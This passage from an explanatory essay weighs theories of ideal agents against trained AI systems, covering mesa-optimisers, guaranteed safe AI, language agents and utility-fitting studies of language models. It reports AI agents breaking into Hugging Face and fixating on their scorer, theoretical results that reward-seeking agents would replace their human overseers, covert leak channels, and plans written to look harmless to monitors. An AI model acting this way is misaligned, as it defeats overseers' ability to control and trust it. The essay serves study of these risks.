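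- Developers in a race may drop the restrictions, and AI systems that design their successors may treat them as obstacles.

None of these is a theorem. They concern cost, competition and oversight, and people who agree about all the mathematics can disagree about them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that expected-utility theory is the wrong standard to design for. People often can't rank two careers or two ways of organising society, because the values at stake have no common measure. An AI that filled in the missing rankings might steer people towards outcomes they had never chosen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather build tools whose preferences are consistent within one task and don't extend beyond it. In 2024 they wrote that most existing AI systems were tools of this kind by default, since a program that can't represent its surroundings can't have the goal of controlling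 them. They treated general-purpose assistants, which do represent the wider world, as a separate and harder case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belong to the harder case, so it is no longer very reassuring that most systems were safe by default in this way. The break-in doesn't affect the argument about what designers ought to build.

### Optimisers that training might produce

Other researchers have tried to connect training to ideal agents without relying on money-pump arguments. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, several of them connected with MIRI, asked when a training process would produce a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning one that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They called such a model a "mesa-optimiser" and the training process the "base optimiser". Their main analogy was evolution,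 which selected for reproduction and produced humans, who make their own plans and can use contraception to avoid reproducing.

They expected search to appear when a task is too varied for stored responses. A model that must handle a million mazes can memorise a million routes or learn one procedure for finding routes, which takes much less space. If training favours compact solutions, it favours the procedure.

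This claim is stronger than the conclusion of the coherence argument, because a mesa-optimiser contains an objective rather than merely acting as if it had one. The same analysis also shows that a model may not pursue the reward it was trained on. If every training maze has its exit in the top right-hand corner, a model that looks for exits and a model that looks for the corner earn the same score, so the score can't determine which one training produces. Results about agents that maximise reward, such as Cohen and colleagues' argument about tampering, therefore don't automatically apply even to a trained system that is an optimiser.

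Hubinger and colleagues offered definitions, arguments and conjectures, but no proof that training yields mesa-optimisers and no clear example from a large model. Their work gave researchers something to look for inside networks. Researchers couldn't get this from the coherence argument, which is only about behaviour.

### A theorem about world models

In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result that applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however it was built. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees the current state in full, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the agent can pursue goals made of up to n steps in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance,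 so a perfect agent has δ = 0.

From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error obeys

$$|\hat P - P| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof estimates probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose pressing a lever opens a door half of the time. The agent has to press it 100 times and can bet that the door will open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, and its first action reveals which bet it has chosen. A competent agent chooses the likelier one. As the threshold rises from 30, the agent switches bets near 50, and the switching point divided by 100 is the estimated probability that a press opens the door. For goals of 201 steps and a perfect agent, the formula guarantees an error of at most 5 percentage points. If δ is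 0.2, the limit rises only to about 5.6 points.

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent competent at many long goals must have learned a predictive model of its world, and that the model must become more accurate as the agent gets better or its goals get longer. They also show that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can do perfectly well without such a model.

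This argument is much stronger than the coherence argument, because its premise is competence, which people can test, and its conclusion rules out competent agents that contain no model. Its assumptions are still demanding. It requires a world that is finite and fully visible, which the real world isn't, and an agent that is competent at every goal of the given length, including pointless ones such as having a door open at most 30 times out of 100. Real systems are good at some things and poor at others. "Contains a model" means only that the information can be recovered from the agent's choices. The proof doesn't locate the model in the network or show that the agent uses it to plan.

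The new theorem leaves the agent's goals almost entirely open, because it assumes the agent is given them. An agent with an excellent model of the world could use it to follow instructions, to seize resources, or, if nobody gave it a goal, to do nothing. Shah had pointed out that a machine could in principle predict the world well and still only twitch, and the theorem is consistent with that.

### Realism about rationality

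Much of this dispute persists even among people who agree about the theorems, because it reflects an older difference of outlook. Richard Ngo described that difference in a 2018 essay and named one side "realism about rationality", the view that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general. Realists expect rationality to resemble momentum, which is mass times velocity for every object. Ngo was sceptical, and contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness, a useful idea that no short formula gives because an organism's fitness depends on its surroundings, its rivals and countless details of its body.

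Realists think the ideal theory captures what matters about a trained system with circular preferences, much as frictionless mechanics does for a ball slowed by friction. They expect departures from the theory to shrink as systems improve. Sceptics see the system as a collection of habits that work in their own settings, and think there is no fact about which single utility function those habits approximate. Ngo similarly argued that there is no canonical way to make a person more intelligent and consistent, so whoever did it would have to make arbitrary choices.

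Ngo and Yudkowsky also argued about this, in remarks that Shah and Yudkowsky later used to start their own exchange. Yudkowsky compared the theory of ideal reasoning to calculus. He said the sensible question for Newton was how he knew that the planets moved as his equations required, and nobody asked him to prove that calculus was powerful. People should likewise ask why real systems would come to resemble the abstraction. Ngo answered that they first needed to settle whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was well defined enough to predict anything. He compared it to the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which Soros can apply to anything and others can't apply at all, and he asked for impressive predictions made in advance.

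The work of Richens and colleagues comes close to what Ngo wanted for the half of the theory that concerns what an agent knows. It defines its terms and identifies something that any agent with a certain kind of competence must have. Realists have no comparable theorem about what an agent wants, and Thornley's agents with incomplete preferences are a reason to doubt that one exists in the simple form they hoped for.

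## The case for starting with designs that can be analysed

Ideal agents may be worth studying even if no trained system closely resembles them. Physicists learned a lot from frictionless planes, which nobody can build. People who favour analysable designs may be making either of two claims. The first is that researchers should start with designs that allow proofs, because the insight will help with whatever companies end up building. The second is that nobody should build a system unless someone can prove the important things about it. This second claim is far more demanding, and evidence against it doesn't count against the first.

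MIRI mostly made the first claim. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, told outside reviewers that building practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal", and that advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. Rob Bensinger, in *Comment on decision theory*, denied that MIRI wanted to make AI systems "decision-theoretic". He said MIRI worked on decision theory because its puzzles pointed to holes in MIRI's understanding of good reasoning. The case for this kind of work rests largely on history.

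### Perfect chess

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly argued that it must have a person hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while moves in a chess game do not.

In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a program that would play chess perfectly. It scores every finished game as 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins, then works backwards. A position with White to move gets the highest score among the positions White can move to, and a position with Black to move gets the lowest. Repeating this back to the opening gives the best first move. Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games, so a machine that checked a million a second would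 need more than 10^106 years.

He therefore also described a practical program that looks a few moves ahead and estimates the value of the positions it reaches, mainly by counting pieces. No computer beat the world champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997.

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares concludes that anyone who can't say how to write a program for an arbitrarily large computer probably isn't ready to write a practical one. Shannon's perfect chess player was useful even though nobody needed to run it, because it supplied the concepts, such as the tree of possible moves and the backward search through it.

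It also had a known relation to the real machine. A practical program counts pieces to estimate the true value of a position, so a programmer knows what the count is meant to approximate. Some shortcuts are proven to give a final choice as good as a full search would. For example, if White has already found a move that guarantees a draw, and Black has a winning answer to the next move White considers, the program can skip Black's other answers to that move.

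Soares then asks what the corresponding program would be for a goal in the real world. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories and laboratories, with the goal of making as much diamond as possible. If the goal were a high score from an indestructible box, an agent like AIXI could in principle reach it without looking inside its hypotheses. The diamond-maker has to look inside them to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count the bonds between them. It also has to keep the same goal when it discovers that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Nobody knew how to write that program, even for a computer with unlimited power.

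MIRI looked for problems of this kind by asking what would remain unsolved if the challenge were much simpler. It kept the problems that people could already work on mathematically, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that nobody could safely hand over to a machine.

The chess precedent fits only in part. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed way of scoring the result, and the diamond problem has neither. Later chess programs also departed from Shannon's plan. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It still searches a tree of moves, which Shannon's analysis explains, but that analysis is little help in finding out what the trained network has learned to look for.

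Soares's rule is also about programs that somebody designs. Training lets a company obtain a program that nobody designed, and chat systems now do many things that no programmer knows how to write down. The rule has therefore done badly as a claim about what people can build, but not as a claim about what they can build safely, since Soares's main worry was that companies would create powerful systems without understanding why they worked.

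He cites two other precedents. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out what machines can compute before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory firm foundations after centuries in which attempts to formalise uncertainty had ended in paradox. Turing's case is the better example of theory coming first, but engineers deliberately built computers to carry out instructions as the theory requires, whereas nobody trains a neural network to match a theory of agents. Kolmogorov formalised a subject that insurers had long used with some success. Both examples are also successes chosen in hindsight. To know how often such work proves useful, one would also have to count the foundational theories that nobody ever found a use for.

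### The ideal heat engine

gsastry, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggested another analogy that might lie behind MIRI's intuitions, between an ideal reasoner and a Carnot engine. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked how much work any engine could get out of heat. His ideal engine has no friction and can run equally well in reverse. In modern terms, if it takes in heat at absolute temperature T_hot and gives off waste heat at T_cold, the share of the heat that it turns into work is

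$$\eta = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

With a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 kelvin, the engine turns one third of the heat it takes in into work. For every 300 joules it takes from the boiler, it does 100 joules of work and passes 200 to the condenser.

No engine working between the same temperatures can be more efficient than Carnot's. If another engine turned 40 percent of its heat into work, it would need only 250 joules from the boiler to do 100 joules of work, and it would pass 150 to the condenser. That work could drive Carnot's engine backwards, taking 200 joules out of the condenser and delivering 300 to the boiler. Together, the two engines would move 50 joules from the cold condenser to the hot boiler with nothing else driving them, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out.

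The proof does not depend on how the rival engine works, so the limit applies to steam engines, petrol engines and designs that nobody has thought of. An engineer whose engine is 20 percent efficient between these temperatures knows how far it falls below the limit and can look for the losses. A theory of ideal agents would be very valuable if it set the same kind of limit for trained systems. The theorem by Richens and colleagues about world models has some of this generality.

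Rohin Shah replied that he wasn't sure an ideal reasoner of this kind existed. Even if it did, he thought researchers were unlikely to find it, understand it deeply and use it to improve machine learning before powerful AI arrived by another route. He was fairly confident that MIRI's newer theories had little to do with understanding AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Another commenter agreed but pointed out that older theories of the same kind, such as game theory and probability theory, had a lot to do with how people build such programs. So they disagreed mainly about whether the newer theories could become as useful, and how soon.

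Another difficulty with the analogy is that Carnot's formula limits how efficient an engine can be but does not help predict when a boiler will burst. Boilers went on exploding for decades after Carnot published it in 1824, and stronger materials, inspections and construction codes did most to make them safe. Alignment researchers need a theory of how AI systems fail, and a theory of peak performance provides one only if the danger comes from high performance itself. Theorists of ideal agents think it does, which is why they find the comparison natural.

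### Cannonballs and the Moon

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (MIRI, 2018) is a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but neither calculus nor Newton's laws. Alfonso thinks a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering. Beth, whose institute also has the initials MIRI, replies that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at anything in the sky. She is trying to work out how fast a cannonball must be fired, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, to circle the planet and return to where it started.

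Newton's physics supplies the answer. In one second, a cannonball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 metres. Over a horizontal distance d, the surface of a planet of radius R curves away by about d²/2R. The ball therefore keeps its height if

$$\frac{d^2}{2R} = 4.9 \text{ m}, \qquad d = \sqrt{9.8 \times 6{,}370{,}000} \approx 7{,}900 \text{ m}$$

so the speed is 7.9 kilometres per second. No cannon can reach that speed, but the calculation explains what an orbit is, and anyone planning a flight to the Moon has to know that.

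Alfonso keeps objecting that real spacecraft won't be fired from cannons. Beth knows this, but she uses cannons because mathematicians already have tools for analysing them. A precise problem also lets other people find her mistakes, whereas someone with a vague design can always answer that his rocket won't fail that way. She thinks the current chance of reaching the Moon is close to zero, and that a theorem about flight in a vacuum, together with some steering jets, could raise it, though she isn't seeking certainty.

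*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an earlier essay version of the rocket analogy, discusses a question that MIRI often heard. In rocket terms, the question is what will go wrong on a flight if nobody develops calculus. People who ask this tend to picture a pilot who can't add up small course corrections fast enough. MIRI was worried about a more basic problem, which is that nobody can plan the route without calculus. It thought that researchers lacked similarly basic tools for reasoning about AI.

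The analogy explains why MIRI did such work. It is weaker as evidence that the work will succeed, because the reader already knows that rockets obey Newton's laws. A spacecraft also behaves more like the idealised cannonball as it leaves the atmosphere, because there is less air to disturb it. The analogy therefore holds only if AI systems also come closer to the ideal as they become more capable, which the coherence argument was supposed to establish. Beth concedes that it is hard to know beforehand which questions will matter.

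*An extended rocket alignment analogy* moves the starting point back to 1400. Someone who wanted to reach the Moon then would have lacked adequate physics, chemistry, materials and precision engineering as well as mathematics, and even the habit of searching for them systematically. It concludes that theoretical and engineering work on neural networks are both reasonable, because nobody knows which missing piece the others depend on.

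Soares gives a general reason to expect problems with the ideal to carry over to real systems. Real systems will use heuristics, but a heuristic that approximates something unworkable probably won't work very well either. He applies this to the Löbian obstacle, though he accepts that people mostly manage to trust themselves. It isn't clear that they do so by approximating a proof. His argument works for systems that approximate the ideal, but critics doubt that trained systems do.

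In notes attached to Soares's comments, Yudkowsky expected only simple ideas to carry over. He used the off switch as an example. The first step was to stop joking about who would hold the switch and recognise that making an AI indifferent to it is an unsolved problem. The next would be to solve the problem for a computer with unlimited processing power, and a version that works with the machine learning of the day would come much later. An early proposal for making an AI indifferent had failed completely, but he still counted it as progress because anyone who knew of it would at least not build a powerful system without noticing the problem. This benefit is modest, and it doesn't depend on trained systems being close to ideal.

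### Exploratory engineering

*Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) makes a similar but more careful case. Exploratory engineering, a term from the engineer Eric Drexler, means working out what known physical laws allow people to build before they have the tools to build it. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman argued that the laws of physics would allow someone to write the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin. In 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on an area smaller than a pinhead. Researchers have likewise designed error correction for quantum computers that nobody could yet build.

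Muehlhauser and Hibbard wanted to apply this method to safety. They wrote that testing and formal verification cover only particular existing systems, whereas mathematical analysis can cover a broad class of future agents. They cited Ring and Orseau's work on agents that take control of their own inputs, and Daniel Dewey's similar result that an agent that depends on people for its rewards will try to replace those people with a mechanism that delivers rewards more reliably. Muehlhauser and Hibbard set aside the original AIXI because it is uncomputable, and relied on versions for a world with a finite amount of information.

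They admit that this stretches Drexler's idea. Feynman could rely on physical laws that apply to every device, but no law requires an AI to maximise expected reward. Their best precedent is the work of the computer scientist Butler Lampson, who asked in 1973 how to stop a program from leaking the private data it works on. He pointed out that a program with no permission to send messages could still signal to an observer by varying how heavily it used the machine. Lampson only had to show that this kind of leak was possible for security researchers to be able to look for it, and he could do that without predicting which computers people would buy.

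Results about ideal agents are most convincing when people use them in Lampson's way, as a source of things to look for. Ring and Orseau published theirs in 2011, long before the agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed so focused on their scorer. Their result only loosely resembles that incident. Ring and Orseau gave no date or probability, and their argument doesn't cover trained systems. Still, they identified a general kind of failure without a working example, which is the most that exploratory engineering is meant to do.

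### Aeroplanes, cars and trial and error

Critics also cite precedents, and in a 2015 online debate about MIRI's methods, one of them used the Wright brothers. By 1900, people had known the basic principles of lift and drag for almost a century, and engines were becoming light enough. The remaining problem was control. Most pioneers thought they could steer an aircraft like a boat, with a rudder, but the Wrights watched birds, saw that they turn by banking, and built wings that twisted so their aircraft could do the same. The critic concluded that nearly all technology comes from steady experiment, and that machine learning was following the same course.

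The Wright brothers' example supports combining theory and experiment better than it supports experiment alone. They could concentrate on control because others had already worked out the basic theory, and they used a wind tunnel to correct the figures they had inherited. Their failures also had limited consequences, since a glider crash might kill the pilot but would not prevent others from trying again.

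Another critic compared AI safety to car safety, which improved piecemeal, largely in response to accidents. He thought engineers might make AI safe in the same way, with off switches and secure containers. He believed that clean mathematical principles could not make a cobbled-together system safe, and that MIRI was neglecting the danger from such systems. He suggested leaving the Löbian obstacle unsolved, because an AI that couldn't trust its successors would be less likely to rewrite itself and run out of control.

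A defender of MIRI replied with a comparison to computer security, where crude fixes help a little but can create a false sense of safety, and tight security has to be part of the design from the start. Cars also don't look for ways around their seat belts. Taylor (2016), in a research agenda on advanced machine-learning systems, similarly argues that a safeguard is unsatisfactory in the long term if it works only because the system doesn't know some discoverable fact or can't think of some strategy. A more capable system may learn the fact or think of the strategy. An unsolved Löbian obstacle would be such a safeguard.

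Soares's MIRI essay gives an example of how testing can mislead. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution did not use the capacitors that a human designer would have used. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested the design on a simulated board with no radio waves, no number of tests would have revealed the flaw.

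The warning about false confidence is sound, but it doesn't favour theory in particular, because a proof about the simulated board would also have left out the radio waves. How much error a society can tolerate also matters. Trial and error is a reasonable method if capabilities grow gradually and failures stay small enough to learn from, but not if the first serious failure can't be undone. Precedents from aviation and motoring can't settle which of these applies to AI.

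### Prosaic alignment

In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the most influential argument for a different starting point. He asked what would happen if developers reached human-level AI by extending methods they already had, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He called this "prosaic" AI and put the chance of it above 10 percent. If today's techniques are enough to build powerful AI, people will need ways to align the systems built with them. Christiano saw no ready method for doing so. He imagined reinforcement learning producing an automated company that maximises profit, first by making cheaper goods and later by influencing governments and extorting rivals.

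He argued against waiting until the details were clearer. Suppose researchers think the most likely architecture has a 25 percent chance of being the right one. Knowing the right one in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient as working on the most likely one now. In general, the gain is at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely architecture. He also thought that alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if AI came within 15 years, and that an early arrival made prosaic AI more likely.

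Some at MIRI believed that aligning such systems was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that such claims are hard to establish, because they cover every solution anyone might think of. He thought the work worthwhile either way, because if the claim were true, the world would urgently need to know, since it would then have to rely on agreements not to build the systems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he also expected prosaic AI to be easier to align than MIRI did. His standard of success was lower too. He wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans had when building them, whereas MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence.

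Ten years later, Christiano's premise looks much stronger than his 10 percent estimate suggested, since the most capable systems are large trained networks. Anyone who wants to start with other systems now has to justify that choice. But his argument is about which systems to study, and it leaves room for theory. A theorem about trained networks would count as prosaic alignment. The argument for studying ideal agents also assumed there would be time for insight to accumulate. Yudkowsky and Soares later came to think that their own alignment research had failed, and stopped concentrating on it.

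### Guaranteed safe AI

The claim that people should build only what they can analyse has its own supporters. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed a family of methods that they called "guaranteed safe AI". Each has three parts:

- A world model: a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification: a precise statement of which effects are acceptable.
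- A verifier: a procedure that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model. The proof may only show that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

Suppose an AI controls the gate of a dam, and its specification is that the water must never rise above 10 metres. According to the world model, rain and rivers raise the level by at most 1 metre an hour, and an open gate lowers it by 2. The controller checks the level every hour and opens the gate for the next hour if the water is above 8 metres. If the level is 8 metres or less at one check, it can't exceed 9 by the next. If it is between 8 and 9, the gate opens and the level falls by at least 1 metre. So water that starts below 8 metres will never rise above 9.

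The proof doesn't depend on how the controller works inside. A neural network could decide everything else about the dam, provided that it can't override the rule about the gate. A learned system could even write the world model and search for the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The proposal therefore requires analysable limits on what a system does, but the system itself can be opaque and needn't be an ideal agent of decision theory. This makes the proposal easier to reconcile with current machine learning than the phrase "build only analysable designs" suggests.

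In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested a related design called "Scientist AI", which has no goals in the world. One part proposes theories to explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it to check the actions of a separate AI agent. Suppose one theory has a weight of 0.9 and puts the chance that an action does serious harm at 0.1 percent, while a second has a weight of 0.1 and puts it at 30 percent. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3, or about 3 percent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would block the action. Like AIXI, the system weighs hypotheses, but it does not maximise reward. It gives an estimate rather than a proof, and somebody still has to train it to give accurate probabilities and decide what counts as harm.

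The largest public attempt to put guaranteed safety into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA planned to spend £59 million on it. One group of researchers was to develop mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs, another was to train AI systems to use them, and a third was to test the results in practical settings such as energy networks, where engineers already have good models and can say fairly precisely what counts as a failure.

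Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that a proof covers only symbols, and that the physical world may not behave like the model. In the dam example, a landslide might raise the water by 3 metres in a minute, or ice might jam the gate. The dam would then overflow even though the proof was correct. For the threats that people fear most, he thought that nobody has a good enough model or enough data about the starting conditions. A proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make anything harmful, for example, would need a model of what every possible sequence does to the human body.

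Defenders accept that every guarantee is relative to a world model, as the three-part definition makes explicit. They reply that a model needn't predict exactly what will happen. The dam's model gave only a maximum inflow, and designers could choose a more cautious maximum. The system could also switch to a simple emergency routine if it detected readings that the model doesn't allow. And written assumptions are easier to criticise than the unstated assumptions behind a set of tests.

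Experience with software supports both sides. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and its developers proved large parts of it correct. In 2011 researchers tested several compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs and found errors in all of them, but the errors in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. So proofs can work extremely well when they are about something digital. But in 2018 researchers announced the Spectre attacks, in which programs extract secrets from the timing of a processor's operations. Proofs about software usually leave out such timing, although Lampson had warned about leaks of this general kind in 1973.

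Dickson's objection is therefore strong against a promise that a general-purpose AI will never do serious harm, and much weaker against a promise about a dam, a compiler or a power grid. Specification is a separate difficulty, because nobody has a definition of harm to a society as precise as "below 10 metres". Waiting for proofs is also expensive, so a company that insists on them may lose to one that doesn't, unless a regulator requires proofs from both.

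### Plans in plain English

In a rival proposal published in 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that "language agents" are safer than agents trained from the start to earn reward. A language agent is a program built around a language model. It stores its goals, memories and plans as ordinary text, and uses the model to revise the plans and choose the next step. In one well-known experiment, researchers filled a simulated town with such agents and gave one of them the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agents spread the invitations, and several came to the party.

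Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this design reduces three familiar dangers. A developer can state a goal in English instead of writing a reward function that might leave something out. The agent doesn't have to infer its goal from past rewards, so it is less likely to end up with the wrong one. And people can read its plans, unlike the numbers inside a network.

This proposal seriously challenges the idea that safety requires mathematical analysis. A supervisor can immediately understand a sentence such as "book the hall for Friday" and object to it, even though the sentence proves nothing. The proposal also needs no formal model of the world, and companies can use it with systems they already have. It is a reminder that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were choosing what to study before anyone had built an agent of this kind.

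The main weakness is that a trained network still writes the text and chooses the actions. The text is a safeguard only if it determines what the agent does. By 2026, researchers who studied monitoring such text had found that it often reveals misbehaviour but can also leave out what drove a decision, which supports the argument only in part. Developers can also weaken the safeguard, for example by rewarding a model for plans that look harmless, which may teach it to write better-looking plans without changing what it does.

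## Tests of whether language models behave like utility maximisers

The case for studying ideal agents is strongest if trained systems come to resemble them as they become more capable. People could only argue about whether this happens until trained systems could answer questions about almost anything. Researchers can now offer a language model thousands of choices and check whether a single utility function fits its answers.

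### Fitting a utility function to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. The model had to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they used both orders because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

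A model often gives different answers to the same question, so they fitted a version of utility theory that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility m and a spread v, and the chance that the model picks outcome x over outcome y is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x - m_y}{s}\right), \qquad \text{where } s = \sqrt{v_x + v_y}$$

The function Φ turns a gap in utility into a probability. If s equals 1, a gap of 0 gives 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 84 percent and a gap of 2 gives 98 percent.

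Suppose the outcomes are a kayak, a horse and $500. A model picks the horse over the kayak 84 percent of the time, and the money over the horse 84 percent of the time. Utilities of 0 for the kayak, 1 for the horse and 2 for the money fit both results. They also predict that the model will pick the money over the kayak 98 percent of the time. If it does, its choices are consistent.

Now suppose the model instead picks the kayak over the money 84 percent of the time. The kayak would then need a higher utility than the money, the money a higher utility than the horse, and the horse a higher utility than the kayak, which is impossible. With equal spreads, the best fit gives all three outcomes the same utility and wrongly predicts 50 percent for every pair.

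Mazeika and colleagues held back some of the choices and checked how well the fitted utilities predicted them. Accuracy rose steadily with the scale of the model, and circular preferences became rarer. A model that chose at random would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, since 2 of the 8 possible patterns of answers are circular. The largest models did so in less than 1 percent. This is a more substantial finding than a utility function for the twitching robot, which only recorded what the robot did, because these utilities predicted choices that weren't used to fit them.

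Ranking guaranteed outcomes doesn't test the axioms about risk, so Mazeika and colleagues also offered models gambles, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Larger models came closer to valuing these as an expected-utility maximiser would. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility for them more than 60 percent of the time.

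Some of the fitted preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Larger models were also more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show models resisting such changes. The results on power are less alarming than instrumental convergence might suggest. Larger models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, and their moderate preference for other kinds of power didn't grow with scale.

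The evidence on completeness is weaker than the evidence on transitivity. Mazeika and colleagues treated a model's preferences as more complete if it chose more decisively, but a question that allows only "A" or "B" can't reveal that a model has no preference. In one of their examples, GPT-4o answered "A" whether the car or the $3,000 was listed first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. They conclude that "always A" is how a model expresses indifference when it has to answer. That is plausible, but an agent that couldn't rank the car against $3,000 might answer the same way. An indifferent agent would choose the money if it were raised by $50, but an agent with incomplete preferences might still have no preference, as with the tickets to Oslo and Athens.

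### Rewording, reordering and declining to choose

Superficial changes to the questions seem to matter little. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and phrasing, and buried the questions in long software logs. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these versions.

The order of the options matters more. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for extra features, then swapped the order of the two alternatives. The larger models favoured one position, but the estimates stayed similar. The smaller models were so biased towards one position that the researchers couldn't fit their statistical model. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes much of the problem and clearly improved their predictions.

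Letting models decline to choose changes the results more. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) re-examined the finding about the value of human lives by comparing a four-point scale, on which GPT-4o had to favour one group, with a five-point scale that included a neutral option. Given the neutral option, GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally regardless of nationality. The exchange rate of 10 to 1 may therefore describe how the model breaks ties when it has to, and may be weak evidence of what it would do if it could refuse to rank people.

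*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested how 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models could answer that two values mattered equally or that it depended on the situation. In abstract comparisons, models gave one of these neutral answers at least 48 percent of the time, and some almost always did. Mahajan and colleagues then compared each model's abstract ranking with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. The two rankings agreed better when they dropped the neutral answers to the abstract questions but still forced a choice in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they also allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

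This suggests that models have some firm priorities and leave many comparisons open, which looks more like the incomplete preferences that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend than a full ranking. But companies train chat models to avoid taking sides, so "it depends" may be a trained way of speaking. The last correlation is also hard to interpret, because so few decisive answers were left to build a ranking from.

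In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) raised a different objection. They argue that a utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices, and that the important test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. They kept 100 of these "ladders" after checks by people and another model, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. This gave 3,000 sequences for each model. A sequence passed if the model never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved.

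An average of 59.5 percent of the sequences passed across 16 model configurations. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. They could therefore identify the improvements, but their choices often didn't reflect them when the alternative was a different outcome. These choices can form a circle, in which a model chooses A over B, improved A over A, and B over improved A. The table gives the share of sequences that passed for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning both off and on, where reasoning means working through the question before answering.

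| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning usually helped, but size did not reliably help, since GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in both columns. Mazeika and colleagues compared models ranging from very weak to very strong, whereas the GPT-5.4 models are all recent, and developers often train small models to imitate large ones. So consistency may well rise with ability over a wide range and still vary for other reasons among strong models.

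The test is strict in that a single small dip makes a whole sequence fail, even though most sequences followed a rising curve closely. But a model that did not respond to the improvements at all would pass, because its curve would be flat. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, and its average curve was unusually flat, so part of that score may reflect a lack of response to the changes.

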